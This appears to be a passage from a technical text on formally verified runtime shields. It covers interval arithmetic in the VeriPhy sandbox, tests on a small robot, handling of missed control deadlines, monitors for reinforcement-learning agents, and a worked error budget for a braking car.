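The machine arithmetic represents each number by two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound on its true value. Lower bounds round down, upper bounds round up, and a result too large for 32 bits becomes infinity. A comparison can therefore be true, false or unknown. For example, if x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 1.5 and 3, then x < y is unknown. The sandbox treats "unknown" as a failed check, so rounding can make the shield stricter but cannot make it accept an unsafe command.

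The proof still assumes that the sensors are exact, because the sandbox stores each reading as an interval of zero width. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could represent sensor errors. The chain also relies on correct sensor and actuator drivers, a correct solver for real arithmetic, and the untrusted controller being unable to overwrite the sandbox's memory.

### Experiments with a small robot

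Bohrer and colleagues tested the code on a wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a laser distance sensor. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of the sensor's software. The sandbox lets the robot drive only if its distance from the obstacle is at least εV, where V is the top speed. With ε = 220 milliseconds, that is 5.5 centimetres.

The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. One controller was correct, and the other sped up to the maximum close to the obstacle. The sandbox overrode the faulty controller when the robot was about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle approached, and followed an obstacle that moved away. Distances in micrometres fitted easily into 32 bits, so limited precision was not a problem.

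In simulations, small sensor disturbances did not trigger false alarms. Large disturbances and an obstacle that moved maliciously set off the physics monitor. The robot then tried to stop, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it always avoided a collision.

Some of the safety depended on margins outside the proof. The model assumes that the robot stops instantly, but the real one needs about 2.5 centimetres, which the team subtracted from the measured distance. The sensor could also be wrong by 3 centimetres in either direction, and it detected obstacles only about 94 per cent of the time. The monitors offer little protection against a missed obstacle. For this robot, the check on the physics is

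d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺) and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε,

which rejects distances that are too small but accepts any that are too large. If the sensor misses a wall and reports a long clear path, both monitors pass and the robot drives on.

*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page, describes later work on robots that follow waypoints. It also describes a new version based on hybrid games, which makes the generated code more robust and supports more kinds of models.

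### Missed deadlines

A proof that covers gaps of up to ε between controller runs guarantees nothing if a gap is longer. Suppose the car from the earlier examples drives at 20 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and ε = 0.1 seconds. The shield allows it to accelerate when it is 42.81 metres from the obstacle. If it accelerates there and the controller next runs 0.1 seconds late, the car needs 45.66 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 5.3 m/s.

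VeriPhy's sandbox detects a late cycle by checking whether t⁺ exceeds ε, and if it does, the sandbox exits the control loop with an error message. The sandbox also clears unused memory in every cycle, which makes delays less likely by keeping the running time predictable. The check runs only when the late cycle reaches it. Because the sandbox waits for the untrusted controller's answer, the check never runs if that controller hangs, and the last command stays in force.

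The fallback therefore has to be ready before the deadline, on hardware that does not depend on the delayed program. For the car, a timer at the brakes can store the command for full braking and apply it if no new command arrives within 0.1 seconds. The timer's reaction time counts towards ε. The agent can have an earlier deadline, so that the shield still has time to send the fallback if a large neural network takes too long.

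An engineer could instead prove the car safe for gaps of 0.2 seconds, so that it tolerates one missed cycle. But the car would then need 45.66 metres to be allowed to accelerate, even when every cycle is on time. The timer keeps the requirement at 42.81 metres.

One stored command is enough for the car because full braking stays safe until the car stops. No single command stays safe for the double integrator whose input changes direction with position, so its actuators would need a timed sequence of commands, like the lists of future actions that Chen and colleagues send in case messages get lost. A machine that has to balance would need a complete backup controller on separate hardware.

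### Monitors for a learning agent

ModelPlex treats the controller as unverified code, so the controller can equally be a learned agent. Fulton and Platzer applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarises the construction. The model's controller must be a list of actions with a guard for each:

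(?P₁; a₁) ∪ (?P₂; a₂) ∪ … ∪ (?Pₙ; aₙ)

For the car, the actions are accelerating and braking. The controller monitor derived from this program restricts the agent to actions whose guards hold, so it acts as a shield. Fulton and Platzer also run the model monitor to detect when the environment no longer matches the proof.

An engineer can add these monitors after training, like the post-shields of Brorholt and colleagues, or keep them active during training as well, like their pre-shields. Another reason to use them during training, according to Platzer, is that the agent learns immediately that an action is unsafe, instead of having to connect a later crash with an earlier decision. In experiments this made learning considerably faster. However, the agent may come to rely on the monitors, and it learns nothing about states outside the proved region unless it can explore them in simulation.

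If the machine leaves the modelled region, a numerical version of the monitors can measure how far outside it is. Fulton and Platzer use this measure as a reward, so that the agent learns to return. The reward makes recovery more likely but does not guarantee it.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a guarantee for a more limited case. The agent starts with several proved models, and the guarantee holds only if at least one of them is accurate. The agent may take only actions that the monitors of all remaining models accept, and it discards a model when that model's predictions fail. It can also choose actions that help to tell the models apart. The shield is strict at first and becomes more permissive as the agent discards wrong models. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) continues this work with safety proofs that contain parameters, so that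 a shield can adapt.

### An error budget for the car

To guarantee safety on real hardware, an engineer has to include all the known errors in one calculation. Suppose a car measures its speed as 20 m/s, its controller runs every T = 0.1 seconds, and each command takes effect L = 0.1 seconds after the sensor reading it is based on. The measured speed may be off by up to e = 0.3 m/s and the measured distance by up to s = 0.5 metres.

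In the worst case, the car is faster and closer than measured, and an earlier command to accelerate is still pending. If the shield permits acceleration again, the car accelerates for τ = T + L = 0.2 seconds before braking can begin. The measured distance must therefore be at least

s + (v + e)τ + Aτ²/2 + (v + e + Aτ)²/(2B) = 47.45 metres.

Adding the errors one at a time shows how much each contributes.

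| Error included | Extra distance | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None (ideal rule) | – | 40.00 m |
| Period of 0.1 s | 2.81 m | 42.81 m |
| Latency of 0.1 s | 2.84 m | 45.66 m |
| Speed error of 0.3 m/s | 1.29 m | 46.95 m |
| Distance error of 0.5 m | 0.50 m | 47.45 m |

The figures depend on the order because the errors interact. The speed error alone would add 1.21 metres, but a faster car also travels further during the period and the latency. The latency adds slightly more than the period because the car has already gained speed. Calculating the margins separately and adding them gives 47.34 metres, which is 11 centimetres too little, so in the worst case the car would hit the obstacle at about 1 m/s.

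Separate margins can also be too large. Suppose the sensor team states a distance error of 2.5 metres, which includes the 2 metres the car travels while the computer processes the reading. If the control engineer then adds the usual allowance for latency, those 2 metres are counted twice and the car needs about 49.4 metres. A single calculation that includes each delay and error only once avoids this. If the shield also stores the pending command and that command is full braking, 44.5 metres are enough.

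The budget assumes that the brakes always deliver 5 metres per second squared. If a wet road reduces this to 4.5, the car needs 52.2 metres. The extra 4.8 metres is more than any other item in the table. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) uses safety proofs to identify such assumptions during development, so that engineers can include them in the conditions under which an automated car may operate.
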